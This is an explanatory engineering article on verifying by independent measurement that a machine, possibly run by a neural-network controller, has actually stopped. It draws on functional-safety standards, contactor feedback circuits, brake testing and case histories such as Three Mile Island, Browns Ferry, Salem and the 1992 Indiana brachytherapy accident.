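# How to confirm from outside that an AI-controlled system has stopped

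## What it means for a stop command to have been carried out

Stop confirmation is the practice of checking by measurement that a machine or industrial process has stopped after someone ordered it to. It belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems such as emergency stops, guard interlocks and the automatic shutdown of chemical plants. A stop command is a signal that orders a system to end a hazardous motion, flow or activity. The stop has been executed if that motion, flow or activity has ended and has not resumed. Software, wires, switches, valves and motors connect the command to its physical effect, and any of them can fail while the operator's screen shows the word "stopped". In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel lamp went out in response to the signal to close a relief valve, although the valve had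 stuck open.

Learned controllers make a stop harder to confirm. Engineers can read a conventional controller's program to find the conditions under which it outputs "stopped", but nobody can predict the behaviour of an opaque controller, usually a trained neural network, by reading its code or parameters. Evidence of a stop then has to come through an independent feedback channel, meaning a sensor, wiring and logic that report the machine's state without passing through the controller.

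### From the request to a stop that holds

One example is a robot arm with a vertical axis that raises and lowers a heavy part. A neural network issues motion targets many times a second, and a motor drive (the power electronics between the supply and the motor) turns them into current. The supply to the drive passes through a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The motor contains a holding brake that springs press shut and an electric current holds open. An encoder measures the position of the axis. The stop button sends a signal to a small safety logic unit, which can by itself switch off the contactor, the drive and the brake current. The unit also sends a stop message to the network.

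The chain starts with the request. A signal from the button's contacts proves that somebody pressed the button, but not that anything downstream received the signal. The next link is the safety unit's logic. If the unit shows its outputs as off, it has processed the request, but an output can stay on after the logic has switched it off, and standard diagnostics may miss this. For instance, the check in Rockwell Automation's *Verify output state* compares an output's actual state with its commanded state only when the command was ON, so it doesn't detect an output stuck on after an OFF command, the fault that would keep the arm's contactor closed.

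The switching device comes third. *What is external device monitoring* (Collins, 2022) explains that auxiliary contacts that move mechanically with a contactor's main contacts can show whether the main contacts opened. Open main contacts prove that the supply no longer reaches the drive, but a heavy axis may still be moving because it coasts after the power is cut. Schneider Electric's drive manual, *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while the machine coasts down.

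The final element is the last device that acts on the physical process. IEC 61511-1, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, defines it as the part that "implements the physical action necessary to achieve a safe state" and gives valves, switchgear and motors as examples (2003 edition, reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Functional safety*, 2009). On a horizontal conveyor, the contactor may be the final element. On the vertical arm, the brake holds the load once the motor loses power, so it is a final element too. A software service in a data centre has no single device of this kind. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes shut-off points ranging from individual chips to network connections, and lists how to verify such an intervention among the questions that a shutdown order raises.

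Final elements differ a good deal in how well their state can be read, and valves are easier to read than brakes. Integrated Publishing's training text *Position Indication Circuitry* lists limit switches and reed switches, which show whether a valve is open or closed, and potentiometers and LVDTs (transformers with a sliding core), which track the valve through its whole travel. *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet from the German accident insurance body DGUV, notes that motor brakes generally have no reliable output for "open" or "closed". Even a perfect open/closed signal would not show the braking torque, which wear or oil on the friction surfaces can reduce until the axis sinks or falls.

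The physical effect is the fifth link. A speed reading of zero proves that the axis was at rest while the encoder measured it, provided that the encoder still turns with the axis. The state of the final element is separate evidence, because a closed valve can leak and a closed brake can slip. VG3's *Vertical recommendations for use* (2026), a European document, sets separate requirements for the two in servo-driven press brakes, which are machines that bend sheet metal. It accepts certain brake arrangements on condition that the controller can remove the motor's torque and that stopping performance is monitored.

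Finally, the system has to stay stopped. The EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to prevent any drift from the stopping position or make sure that it presents no risk. A single zero-speed reading can't show that an axis will stay in place, so a person or device has to keep monitoring it for as long as someone might stand under it.

### Sent, acknowledged and measured

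Operators' displays mix up three reports. "Command sent" means the stop message left the button, the console or the logic. "Command acknowledged by the controller" means the controller returned a message about it. "State measured at the machine" means a sensor on the final element or the process returned a value. Only the third is direct evidence of whether the machine has stopped.

A single setting in control-room software can change what a displayed value confirms. Schneider Electric's *Configure the DNP3-Specific Control Properties on DNP3 Output Points* describes a check box that sets when the displayed value of an output changes. If the box is ticked, the software updates the value once the control has succeeded; otherwise it waits for the remote device to return the value. The number on the screen looks the same either way. For a proper check, the engineer adds a second input. In Schneider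 Electric's *Worked Example*, the software compares a feedback value from the device with high and low limits after each command and raises an alarm if the value is outside them.

Spacecraft operators, who cannot inspect the craft in person, have divided acknowledgement into finer stages. The European space standard ECSS (2008) treats verifying the start, progress and completion of a command as separate capabilities of a service. According to the explanatory page *PUS Service*, each command in the related standard for data packets carries four flags that let the sender request reports of acceptance, start, progress and completion. These reports are much better than a bare "received". But software on board still produces the completion report, so an operator who needs to know whether a thruster valve closed would also want a pressure or temperature reading.

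### Why the controller's own word is weak evidence

An acknowledgement can be wrong in at least three ways. First, the controller may be faulty, with the part of the software that writes status messages still running after the part that drives the outputs has failed. A watchdog, a timer that the software must keep resetting, catches a frozen program but not one that resets the timer on schedule while still driving the motor. Second, the controller's estimate of the arm's position may be wrong. If it calculates the position from the commands it has issued, or from an encoder with a slipped coupling, it will output "stopped" even if the load is descending. Third, the message may not match the state that the controller's own sensors show. In a neural network, the message is another trained output, and nobody can tell from the parameters when it will match the arm's motion.

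The operator sees the same word in each case, so a diagnosis of the controller is of little help at the moment of the stop. What counts is how much more often the message appears after a successful stop than after a failed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one stop in 1,000 fails, and that the controller acknowledges 99% of successful stops and 90% of failed ones. The chance that the stop failed in spite of an acknowledgement is then

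(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. The message has taught the operator almost nothing. Now suppose that a separate sensor reads "at rest" after 99% of successful stops and after only 1% of failed ones. The same sum gives about 1 in 99,000.

That gain depends on the sensor failing for different reasons from the controller. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the opposite case a common cause failure, in which one or more events disable two or more separate channels and the whole system fails as a result. A monitor that takes the arm's position from the network's own log is exposed to this kind of failure by design. A monitor with its own encoder is also exposed, though less obviously, if it shares a power supply with the controller and a voltage dip can freeze both at their last values.

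Engineers put a number on what automatic checks catch. Diagnostic coverage, for the failures that would prevent a stop, is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. What remains is the rate of dangerous undetected failures:

undetected rate = (1 − diagnostic coverage) × total dangerous rate.

If a contactor failed dangerously twice in a million hours and the checks caught 90% of those failures, the other 0.2 failures per million hours would stay hidden until a manual test or a real emergency. An acknowledgement that appears whether or not the contactor opened doesn't help catch any of them.

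### Stop categories

Removing the power is not always the best way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to robot arms. In category 0, the system removes power at once. In category 1, it brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. In category 2, it also brings the robot to rest under control but leaves the power on.

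Category 0 requires the least from the controller and gives the least orderly stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path; in category 1, the arm stays on the path. The standard calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop, and a note to that definition, which the web article *Stop Categories* reproduces, adds that the term implies no particular state of any mechanical or hydraulic brake. "Category 0 complete" therefore means that the power is off, but not necessarily that anything is holding the load.

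Category 1 stops differ in what triggers the removal of power. The robot controller in ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* removes it after about one second of braking with the motors, whereas Universal Robots gives standstill as the condition. A timer cuts the power even if the braking goes wrong, but the axis may still be moving at that point. Waiting for standstill avoids this but makes the power cut depend on a correct speed reading. If a neural network controls the machine, neither the timer nor the speed measurement should run through the network, and it would be sensible for the drive to follow a fixed braking ramp instead of one set by the network. Even a fixed ramp may carry no safety guarantee. Schneider Electric, for example, classes the controlled part of its category 1 stop as not safety-relevant.

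A category 2 stop relies entirely on continued control. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) normally requires the energy supply to the actuators to be cut once hazardous functions have stopped. Where operations need a stop that leaves the energy on, the regulation requires that "the stop condition shall be monitored and maintained".

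### The broken wire, and the load that falls

Designers usually arrange the stop circuit so that current means "run" and the absence of current means "stop". The arm's contactor stays closed only while current flows through its coil, and pressing the stop button interrupts that current. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts it, so these faults stop the arm. In the opposite arrangement, where current has to flow to cause the stop, a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* attributes the dominance of the first design to this fail-safe principle, but notes that some protective actions need energy. Criterion 23 of the US nuclear rules, as summarized by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), similarly requires protection systems to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state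 if they are disconnected or lose energy.

The design protects against faults that interrupt the current, but not against welded contacts or a short circuit that keeps feeding the coil after the button has opened. It also depends on the machine being safe without power.

For the vertical arm, this assumption depends on one brake. The process standard in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows that in some situations a safe state, in which the system no longer threatens harm, exists only while control continues. An arm with a failed brake is in that situation. Universal Robots' *Finding the Faulty Joint* warns that once the power goes, the affected joint will probably be unable to keep the arm from sliding down. The company's robots therefore test whether the brakes have engaged before powering off the motors, according to Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System*. If the brakes have not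 engaged, the motors stay on and hold the arm still until an operator powers it off in a controlled way. In that case, the safe response to a stop command is to keep the power on for a while, which looks exactly like a failed contactor from the supply side.

### What the arm's devices could report

After a stop, each device on the arm could supply a different piece of evidence.

| Device | Possible signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
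|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button and safety logic | Input open, outputs off | The request reached the logic | Everything downstream |
| Neural network | "Stopped" message | The network produced the message | Whether the axis is moving |
| Contactor | Position of its auxiliary contacts | The supply to the drive is open | Coasting, a falling load |
| Motor drive | Torque disabled, motor current zero | The motor is not driving the axis | Motion from momentum or gravity |
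| Holding brake | Release current off | Nothing electrical is holding the brake open | Whether the brake closed, and how much it can hold |
| Encoder | Position and speed | The axis is at rest during the measurement | A slipped coupling, a frozen signal, later drift |

An encoder reading can show that the brake is holding the load only after the motor's torque has been removed. While the drive still has power, an unchanging encoder value may only mean that the motor is carrying the load, and the brake could be worn smooth. The test in SEW-Eurodrive's *Passive brake testing* activates safe torque off, a drive function that removes the energy a motor needs to produce torque, and then checks that the axis moves no more than permitted while only the load pulls on the brake. ABB's *Brake testing* (2021) describes a manual version, in which a technician moves each axis to the position of greatest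 static load, switches the motors off and looks for movement.

DGUV asks for a harder test, which applies a torque of 1.3 times the load at least once every eight hours or every shift. It also points out that a brake that passes by holding a load at rest can still take longer than before to stop a moving one.

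## Accidents in which the display and the equipment disagreed, 1979 to 1992

Operators relied on remote signals that equipment had stopped long before neural networks controlled machines. In four US cases between 1979 and 1992, official investigators compared the signals in a control room with what the equipment had done. Engineers understood the controllers in all four cases, but the problems came from what the sensors measured and how people used the readings.

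A direct indication comes from a sensor that measures the device or quantity the operator wants to know about. A derived indication comes from something else, such as the command, a neighbouring component or a related measurement, and is right only while that source still corresponds to the actual state of the device or quantity.

### Three Mile Island and the relief valve

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost feedwater to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. Within 3 to 6 seconds a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the circuit at a steady pressure, and at 9 to 12 seconds the reactor shut down automatically. By 12 to 15 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch (psi) and the valve should have closed, according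 to the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), but it stuck open.

The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for one.

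The operators then misread a different instrument. The water level in the pressurizer began to rise after a minute and went off the top of its scale between 4 and 11 minutes. They apparently took this to mean that the circuit was too full, and they shut off one emergency injection pump at about 4½ minutes and a second at about 10½. But the circuit was losing water through the valve, and steam had formed elsewhere in it. The level sensor gave a direct reading of the water in the pressurizer, but the operators were using it as a derived indication of the water around the reactor core, which was no longer valid with steam in the circuit.

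*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, puts the water loss in the first 100 minutes at some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the circuit's capacity. The water escaped through the relief valve and the system that normally lets water out of the circuit. The core began to heat up after 1¾ to 2 hours. At about 2.3 hours, an operator stopped the discharge by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line as the relief valve.

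Several signs that did not depend on the lamp's circuit contradicted the lamp. Pressure in the cooling circuit kept falling and reached 1,350 psi at six minutes. A sump pump in the reactor building started at 7½ minutes, which indicated that water was collecting there. At 15 minutes, the valve's continuing discharge burst a rupture disk on the tank that received it.

The most direct sign that the valve had stuck open was a high temperature in the pipe downstream of it, but that pipe had already been hot before the accident. The plant's procedures required operators to close the block valve if the temperature exceeded 130°F. The President's Commission found that temperatures had been well above that limit and that the block valve was still open. A high reading was therefore poor evidence that the valve had just stuck open. Lit alarms were also poor evidence of a new fault. A shift supervisor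 testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit in the control room.

A relief valve had also stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant of similar design, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency injection as the pressurizer level rose. That reactor was running at only about 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators recognised that the valve was open and closed the block valve. A week after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered operators of reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to review any similar events at their plants and to instruct their staff not to rely on pressurizer level alone.

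Section 50.34(f) of the US federal nuclear rules now requires plants within its scope to have a direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. For plants already running, the NRC's 1980 guidance accepted either a position detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. Flow is strictly a derived indication of the valve's position, but it directly indicates a leak, which is what the operators at Three Mile Island most needed to know about.

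### Browns Ferry and the half-inserted rods

A lamp connected to a real position switch can still fail to show the operator whether the system has stopped. On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama were shutting the reactor down to repair a leak in its feedwater piping. The procedure called for a manual scram, the rapid insertion of all 185 control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. A piston drives each rod. An inlet valve admits high-pressure water below the piston, and an outlet valve lets the water above it escape into the scram discharge volume, a set of large pipes that should be empty.

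After the operators started the scram at 01:31, the blue "scram" lamps for all the rods lit up. Inspectors from the NRC (1980) traced each lamp to position switches on the rod's inlet and outlet valves, and the lamp lit only if both valves were open. The lamps directly and correctly showed that the valves had opened, but 76 rods, all on the east side of the core, had stopped partway in.

The operators found this out from the rod position readings, which they took after every scram. Neutron detectors, which measured the chain reaction more directly, indicated that it had ended in the core as a whole, and a printout at 01:32 showed no area with excessive power. The reaction had therefore stopped, but the operators could not immediately show that it would stay stopped. According to the plant owner's preliminary conclusions, the plant did not immediately have the minimum margin its licence required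 against the chain reaction restarting.

The operators first tried to drive the rods in one at a time. An interlock that enforces the normal order of rod movements blocked them, because so many rods were out of sequence. They then reset the scram, which allowed some water to drain from the discharge volume, and scrammed again. The NRC inspectors' record gives this sequence:

| Scram | Time | Draining time beforehand | Rods still partly out afterwards |
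|---|---|---|---|
| First, manual | 01:31:16 | none | 76 |
| Second, manual | 01:37:20 | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third, manual | 01:39:12 | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | 01:45:17 | 160 seconds | 0 |

The rods moved further the longer the pipes had drained. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, used this pattern to work out how much water had been in the east-side pipes. Those pipes drained at about 11.6 gallons a minute, which would have freed some 18 gallons of space before the second scram and 10 before the third. These figures fairly closely match tests by the manufacturer, General Electric, which implied that the observed rod movements needed about 20.5 and 9 gallons. The same method put the free space before the first scram at about 40 gallons, or less than half a gallon for each of the roughly 90 rods on the east side. A full stroke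 of one rod pushes out about 0.75 gallons, plus leakage past the seals, and the designers had allowed about 3.3 gallons of empty space per rod.

The plant did have sensors to warn of water in the discharge volume. Six float switches sat on a separate tank on the west side of the reactor, and four of them would trigger an automatic scram once the tank held 50 gallons. The east pipes emptied into this tank through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped only 1 foot 7 inches along the way. Lanik found that water could collect in the east pipes faster than it drained through this line, while the tank itself drained quickly enough to stay nearly empty. The switches could therefore fail to detect a dangerous amount of water in the east pipes even with every pipe clear. They measured only the level in the tank, which the designers had treated as an indication of the level in the pipes.

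Investigators found a clue in the switch timings only afterwards. In earlier scrams the tank had taken 42 to 54 seconds to fill to the 50-gallon level, but this time it took 19. Water already in the east pipes would explain the difference. Investigators suspected that a blocked vent or drain line had left the water there, but they never found a blockage, and the cause remains uncertain.

Within a week, the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) ordered the operators of similar reactors to check the pipes for water within three days and to perform one manual and one automatic test scram within 20 days. It also required operators to trip the recirculation pumps and insert the rods by hand or by repeated scrams if five or more adjacent rods, or 30 or more in total, had not gone in beyond a set position. Browns Ferry's emergency instructions did not cover a partial failure, according to Lanik. Its operators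 improvised well, and the NRC inspectors rated their response highly, but another crew without instructions might have done worse.

The misplaced sensors were remedied in stages. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17 Supplement No. 1* (1980) describes how Browns Ferry installed ultrasonic sensors on the discharge volume's pipes to monitor the water level continuously. Later design criteria required the instrumented tank to be connected so closely to the pipes that the switches would act while there was still room for a scram. NRC analysts also identified a related hazard through analysis. Low air pressure could let the outlet valves drift slightly open without any indication in the control room, and the leakage could fill the pipes without moving any rods. The NRC ordered an automatic scram on low air pressure, so that the rods would go in while the pipes still had enough room.

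### Salem and the trip that nobody checked

Failures can also go unnoticed when the stop succeeds. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, electromagnets hold up the control rods, and the rods drop when circuit breakers cut the current. The plant has two of these reactor trip breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

On 22 February 1983, during a routine startup at 20% power, the protection system sent an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators also tripped the reactor by hand, which opened the breakers and dropped the rods. According to a later NRC analysis, the staff's investigation focused on why the operators had tripped the reactor and did not reveal the breaker failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* relates the NRC's finding that control-room indications and computer data had shown the failure, but that workers had not realised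 it before they restarted the plant.

Three days later, at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell to the level that triggers an automatic trip. Again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and this time it was clear that the breakers had stayed closed after receiving a valid automatic signal. The second event led to the discovery of the first, according to the NRC evaluation that preceded the plant's restart.

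On 22 February the operators saw, correctly, that the reactor had shut down. The indication showed the reactor's state directly, but it could not show whether the automatic trip had worked, because rods at the bottom of the core look the same whether an automatic signal or a manual command put them there. Distinguishing the two required a record of the times of the automatic signal, the manual command and the opening of the breakers.

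The fault was in the undervoltage attachment, which should open the breaker when its control current disappears. The current was cut, as the fail-safe arrangement described earlier requires, but the attachment's latch was binding. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual trip also energised a separate coil, the shunt trip, which opened the breakers. Having two breakers in series gave little protection against a maintenance fault common to both. No automatic check exercised the latches, so diagnostic coverage for this fault was effectively zero until somebody tested them.

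As part of the case for restart, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) presented NRC staff's work on how often the plant should test the breakers. On 8 July 1983 the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* to the owners of all US power reactors. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance that should cause a scram but does not.) Owners had to show that they tested trip components after maintenance and could test each way of opening a breaker independently. At plants with this type of breaker, the automatic signal had to operate the shunt trip as well.

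The letter also dealt with the missed evidence of 22 February. It required owners to have a procedure for analysing every unscheduled shutdown and deciding whether the reactor could safely restart, and recorded data good enough to show whether the safety equipment had worked properly. Staff now had to establish that each part of the protection system had worked, as well as why the reactor had tripped. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, the largest fine it had imposed until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

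### Indiana, Pennsylvania, and the alarm that staff discounted

High-dose-rate brachytherapy treats cancer from inside the body. A machine called an afterloader pushes a tiny radioactive source on the end of a wire through a catheter into the tumour, holds it there for a set time and pulls it back into a shielded safe. The stop command is the order to retract. The accident in the town of Indiana began with a broken wire, unlike the Therac-25 overdoses of the 1980s, which involved errors in a radiotherapy machine's software.

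On 16 November 1992, the Indiana Regional Cancer Center treated an 82-year-old woman with an Omnitron 2000 afterloader and an iridium-192 source of about 3.7 curies. The staff had difficulty placing the source in one of her five catheters, and a short piece of wire containing the source broke off in that catheter. The machine retracted the rest of the wire. Its console showed the source as safely retracted, but a separate radiation monitor on the treatment room wall flashed red.

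The technologists noticed the alarm, knew what the console showed and went in. One of them unplugged the monitor and plugged it back in to reset it, according to the NRC's *Oncology Services Corp., Harrisburg, PA; Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalties* (1995). Nobody checked the patient with the hand-held radiation meter available at the centre. The NRC's *Bulletin 92-03* (1992) reports that the staff believed the wall monitor was giving a false signal. They sent the patient back to her nursing home with the source still inside her.

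The patient died five days later. The NRC's *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993) reports that the coroner gave the cause of death as acute radiation exposure and its consequences, and that more than 90 other people were exposed between 16 November and 1 December. A metre from the source, the dose rate was about 2,000 millirem an hour, a thousand times the hourly limit for areas open to the public. The NRC announced at the time that the source was discovered because it set off another radiation monitor on 27 November, at the entrance to a waste facility in Warren, Ohio, where people acted on the alarm.

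Medtech Insight reported that Omnitron later planned to measure the wire as it went out and as it came back, compare the two lengths, and add a detector inside the machine to sense the source itself. These plans suggest that the console had lacked such checks, and its indication was based on the position of the wire rather than the source. The wall monitor had no connection to the afterloader and responded to the radiation, which was the actual hazard. By the standards of the cases above, it was an excellent independent channel, and its reading that day was correct.

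The centre's licence barred staff from re-entering the room until the monitor indicated a safe condition. If the monitor failed, treatment had to end, and nobody could go in without a portable meter or an audible dosimeter. The NRC pointed out that these rules applied whatever the technologists believed about the monitor. If they thought it was working, the alarm barred them from the room, and if they thought it was faulty, they needed a portable instrument. The NRC also rejected the argument that the wall monitor had provided the required check. Once the monitor and the console disagreed, only a third, independent measurement could show which was right.

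Oncology Services Corporation, which ran the centre, disputed much of this. It said that the physician had not known about the alarm before he went in, that the monitor was no longer flashing when he was in the room, and that the staff had followed training approved by the NRC. It also complained that the NRC had never asked it to require a hand-held survey after each treatment. The NRC replied that interviews showed the physician had known, and it imposed $280,000 in penalties for this and other violations. In a separate case over a ban on the physician, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (1994) noted that no hearing had yet tested the NRC staff's allegations about the accident. It is therefore less certain that the physician knew about the alarm than that the monitor flashed, the console indicated a safe source, and nobody took a third reading.

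It is easy to put the technologists' decision down to carelessness, but a rule has to work for careful people too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the source stays behind once in 10,000 treatments, that the monitor detects 99% of these failures, and that it also gives a false alarm after one normal treatment in 50. After an alarm, the chance that the source is still in the patient is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.005,

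or about 1 in 200. Staff who dismiss the alarm will be right about 199 times out of 200, and each of those times will make the next alarm easier to dismiss. An independent channel therefore needs a rule about who must believe it, and the rule can't depend on how likely the alarm seems. Everyone in the room has to treat the source as exposed until a named person has taken a reading that settles the matter. It would also be sensible to forbid resetting the monitor before then, since a reset destroys the disagreement without resolving it.

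In Bulletin 92-03, issued on 8 December 1992, the NRC asked users of the Omnitron 2000 either to stop using the machine or to survey every patient with a suitable instrument immediately after treatment, before the patient left the shielded room. Staff had to do this in addition to any reading from the wall monitor, and document the survey with initials or a signature. They no longer had to decide whether an alarm was credible, because they surveyed the patient whether or not one had sounded.

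The day before, a source had broken off in the same way at a sister centre in Pittsburgh. Staff there discovered the break at the end of the treatment and recovered the source. The NRC estimated the patient's dose from the source outside the body at 0.5 to 1 rem, comparable to the dose from many routine diagnostic procedures.

Omnitron changed its software in September 1993. After any emergency retraction by the backup motor, the afterloader sounds an alarm, displays "CHECK RAD MONITOR" on the console, and stays out of use until someone services it, according to Lott (1995), in *Part 21 Report*. During such a retraction, the machine moves its length-measuring encoders away from the wire so that they can't obstruct it, and therefore can't record how much wire came back. The lock-out covers only these retractions. If a wire breaks and the main drive returns the stump normally, staff still depend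 on a measurement of the radiation itself.

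## Safety circuits that check whether their switches opened, from the 1990s

In the accidents described so far, people had to notice that a stop had failed or only partly worked, and then act on it. Many safety circuits on factory machines instead check their own switches automatically after a stop and block the next start if one has stayed closed. Engineers call this external device monitoring. In 1996 the European standard EN 954-1 sorted machine safety circuits into categories by how well they withstand faults, and later standards added failure probabilities. Those probabilities show how much a second switch improves safety, which depends mostly on whether both switches can fail for the same reason.

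### Two contactors and a feedback loop

A contactor can fail to open because its contacts have welded. Switching a large current draws an arc, which can melt the contact surfaces and fuse them. The contacts then stay closed even when the coil loses its current. The robot arm described earlier has only one contactor between the supply and the drive, so the drive would stay powered if that contactor welded.

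Designers therefore put two contactors in series, so the supply goes off if either opens. But the arm stops the same way whether both contactors opened or only one did, just as the rods at Salem dropped whether or not the automatic trip had worked. Without a check, the arm could run for years on one good contactor until that one welded too.

The check uses an auxiliary contact in each contactor. The main contacts are "normally open", which means they close only while the coil has current. The auxiliary contact is "normally closed", so it closes only while the coil has no current. A rigid mechanical link joins the two and, as Collins explains, prevents them from being closed at the same time. A closed auxiliary contact is therefore good evidence that the main contacts are open. Without the link, the auxiliary contact could close while a main contact was still welded shut.

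Schneider Electric's *External Device Monitoring (EDM)* shows the arrangement with two contactors, K3 and K4. Applied to the arm, a stop and restart would go as follows:

1. While the arm runs, the safety module supplies both coils. The main contacts are closed and both auxiliary contacts are open.
2. Someone presses the stop button, and the module switches off both coils.
3. If both contactors open, both auxiliary contacts close. They sit in series in a feedback loop, so 24 volts now reaches the module's monitoring input.
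4. If K3 has welded, K4 still opens and the drive loses its supply. K3's auxiliary contact can't close, so the loop stays open and no voltage reaches the input.
5. Someone presses the start button. The module checks the loop before it energises the coils, finds it open and refuses to start.

If an auxiliary contact welds shut, the link also keeps that contactor's main contacts from closing, so the machine doesn't run.

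A short circuit across the loop would put 24 volts on the monitoring input whether or not the contactors had opened. Schneider Electric's module checks the loop only when it evaluates the conditions for a start, not while its outputs are on, so with simple series wiring the short circuit could register as two open contactors. Two-channel wiring, which connects K3 and K4 to separate inputs, lets the module detect the short circuit.

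Another remedy is to check that the feedback signal changes. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) come from the organisations that EU countries authorise to examine machinery. One sheet covers injection moulding machines on which a contactor cuts off the hydraulic pump as a second shut-off device. The control system must monitor the change in the contactor's feedback signal at least once every time the guard opens and closes, and allow another cycle only if it finds no fault. The signal from a shorted loop never changes, so this check would reveal the short.

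The circuit doesn't depend on what controls the machine. In the example circuit in *Dual-channel Safety Door Monitoring* (2017), an ordinary programmable controller switches K3 and K4 during normal work, but a safety module controls the 24-volt supply behind them. When someone presses the emergency stop, the module removes that supply and both contactors drop out, whatever the controller is commanding. The module restores the supply only if:

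- the emergency stop button is unlocked and the guard door is closed
- the controller has engaged the door lock
- the feedback loop is closed
- someone has pressed and released the start button

A neural network could take the controller's place and the loop would give the same evidence about the contactors.

### Testing a stop that nobody uses

External device monitoring finds a welded contactor only when the contactor next has to open, because a welded contact looks the same as a healthy closed one while the machine runs. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives relays and contactors as the classic example of components whose faults typically show only on demand. If a guard door opens every minute and opens the contactors each time, the circuit will find a weld within about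 a minute, but a weld could stay hidden for years if the contactors open only in an emergency.

Long periods without switching may also make the fault more likely. According to an article on Voltimum, a trade website, contactors have a high probability of failing to open after weeks, months or years with the coil energised. This warning comes from a vendor and is rather general, but it is consistent with the argument for regular tests.

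Standards and guidance therefore set maximum intervals between tests. The maximum depends on the circuit's category and its performance level (PL), which runs from a, the least reliable, to e. Categories 3 and 4 both have redundant channels, but Category 4 has stricter fault detection. For relays and contactors, the intervals come from CNB/M's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024), an older collection from the notified bodies. Hauke and colleagues report the same limits in the guard-interlock standard ISO 14119. They also report the limits for motor drives in IEC 61800-5-2, which apply if a test would interrupt the machine's work and no reasonable technical solution avoids the interruption.

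| Equipment | Required level | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two-channel relays or contactors | PL e, Category 3 or 4 | 1 month |
| Two-channel relays or contactors | PL d, Category 3 | 12 months |
| Motor drives | PL e, Category 4 | 1 day |
| Motor drives | PL e, Category 3 | 3 months |
| Motor drives | PL d, Category 3 | 1 year |

The contactor sheet relates to the EU's older Machinery Directive. The notified bodies' May 2026 list for the new Machinery Regulation did not yet include an equivalent sheet.

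A single-channel circuit needs far more frequent tests, because nothing else will stop the machine if the channel has failed. Hauke and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, 100 tests for every expected use of the safety function, so an emergency stop that people use once a year would need a test every three or four days. At 25 tests per use, the probability of failure rises by about 10% at most, but with fewer tests, whether one comes before the emergency is largely luck. The rule doesn't apply if the circuit can test itself when the safety function is needed and still reach the safe state in time.

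CNB/M recommends that the machine's control system start the test or, if that is impossible, at least remind the user to do it. Written instructions are the last resort because, as Hauke and colleagues explain, people often skip manual tests out of idleness, pressure of work or poor organisation. On a machine with a learned controller, it would be sensible to put the timer that starts the test in the safety module, so that the test doesn't depend on the controller.

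### Categories, coverage and performance levels

EN 954-1 described how a safety circuit should behave after a fault, but not how often faults would occur. Its successor, ISO 13849-1, kept the categories and added a quantitative assessment, according to Euchner's *Safety of Machinery* (2012). IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4) for the same purpose. The current edition of ISO 13849-1, from 2023, includes several clauses taken from a companion standard on validation, according to ISO's draft revision of that standard (2026).

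The five categories build on each other. The highest performance levels below are those that Hauke and colleagues give for the 2015 edition.

| Category | Design | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, basic safety principles | The stop may fail | b |
| 1 | One channel, well-tried components | The stop may fail, but the fault is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with periodic tests | The stop may fail until a test finds the fault | d |
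| 3 | Redundant channels that detect some faults | The stop still works, but undetected faults can add up | e |
| 4 | Redundant channels with high fault detection | The stop still works, and the design also deals with accumulated faults | e |

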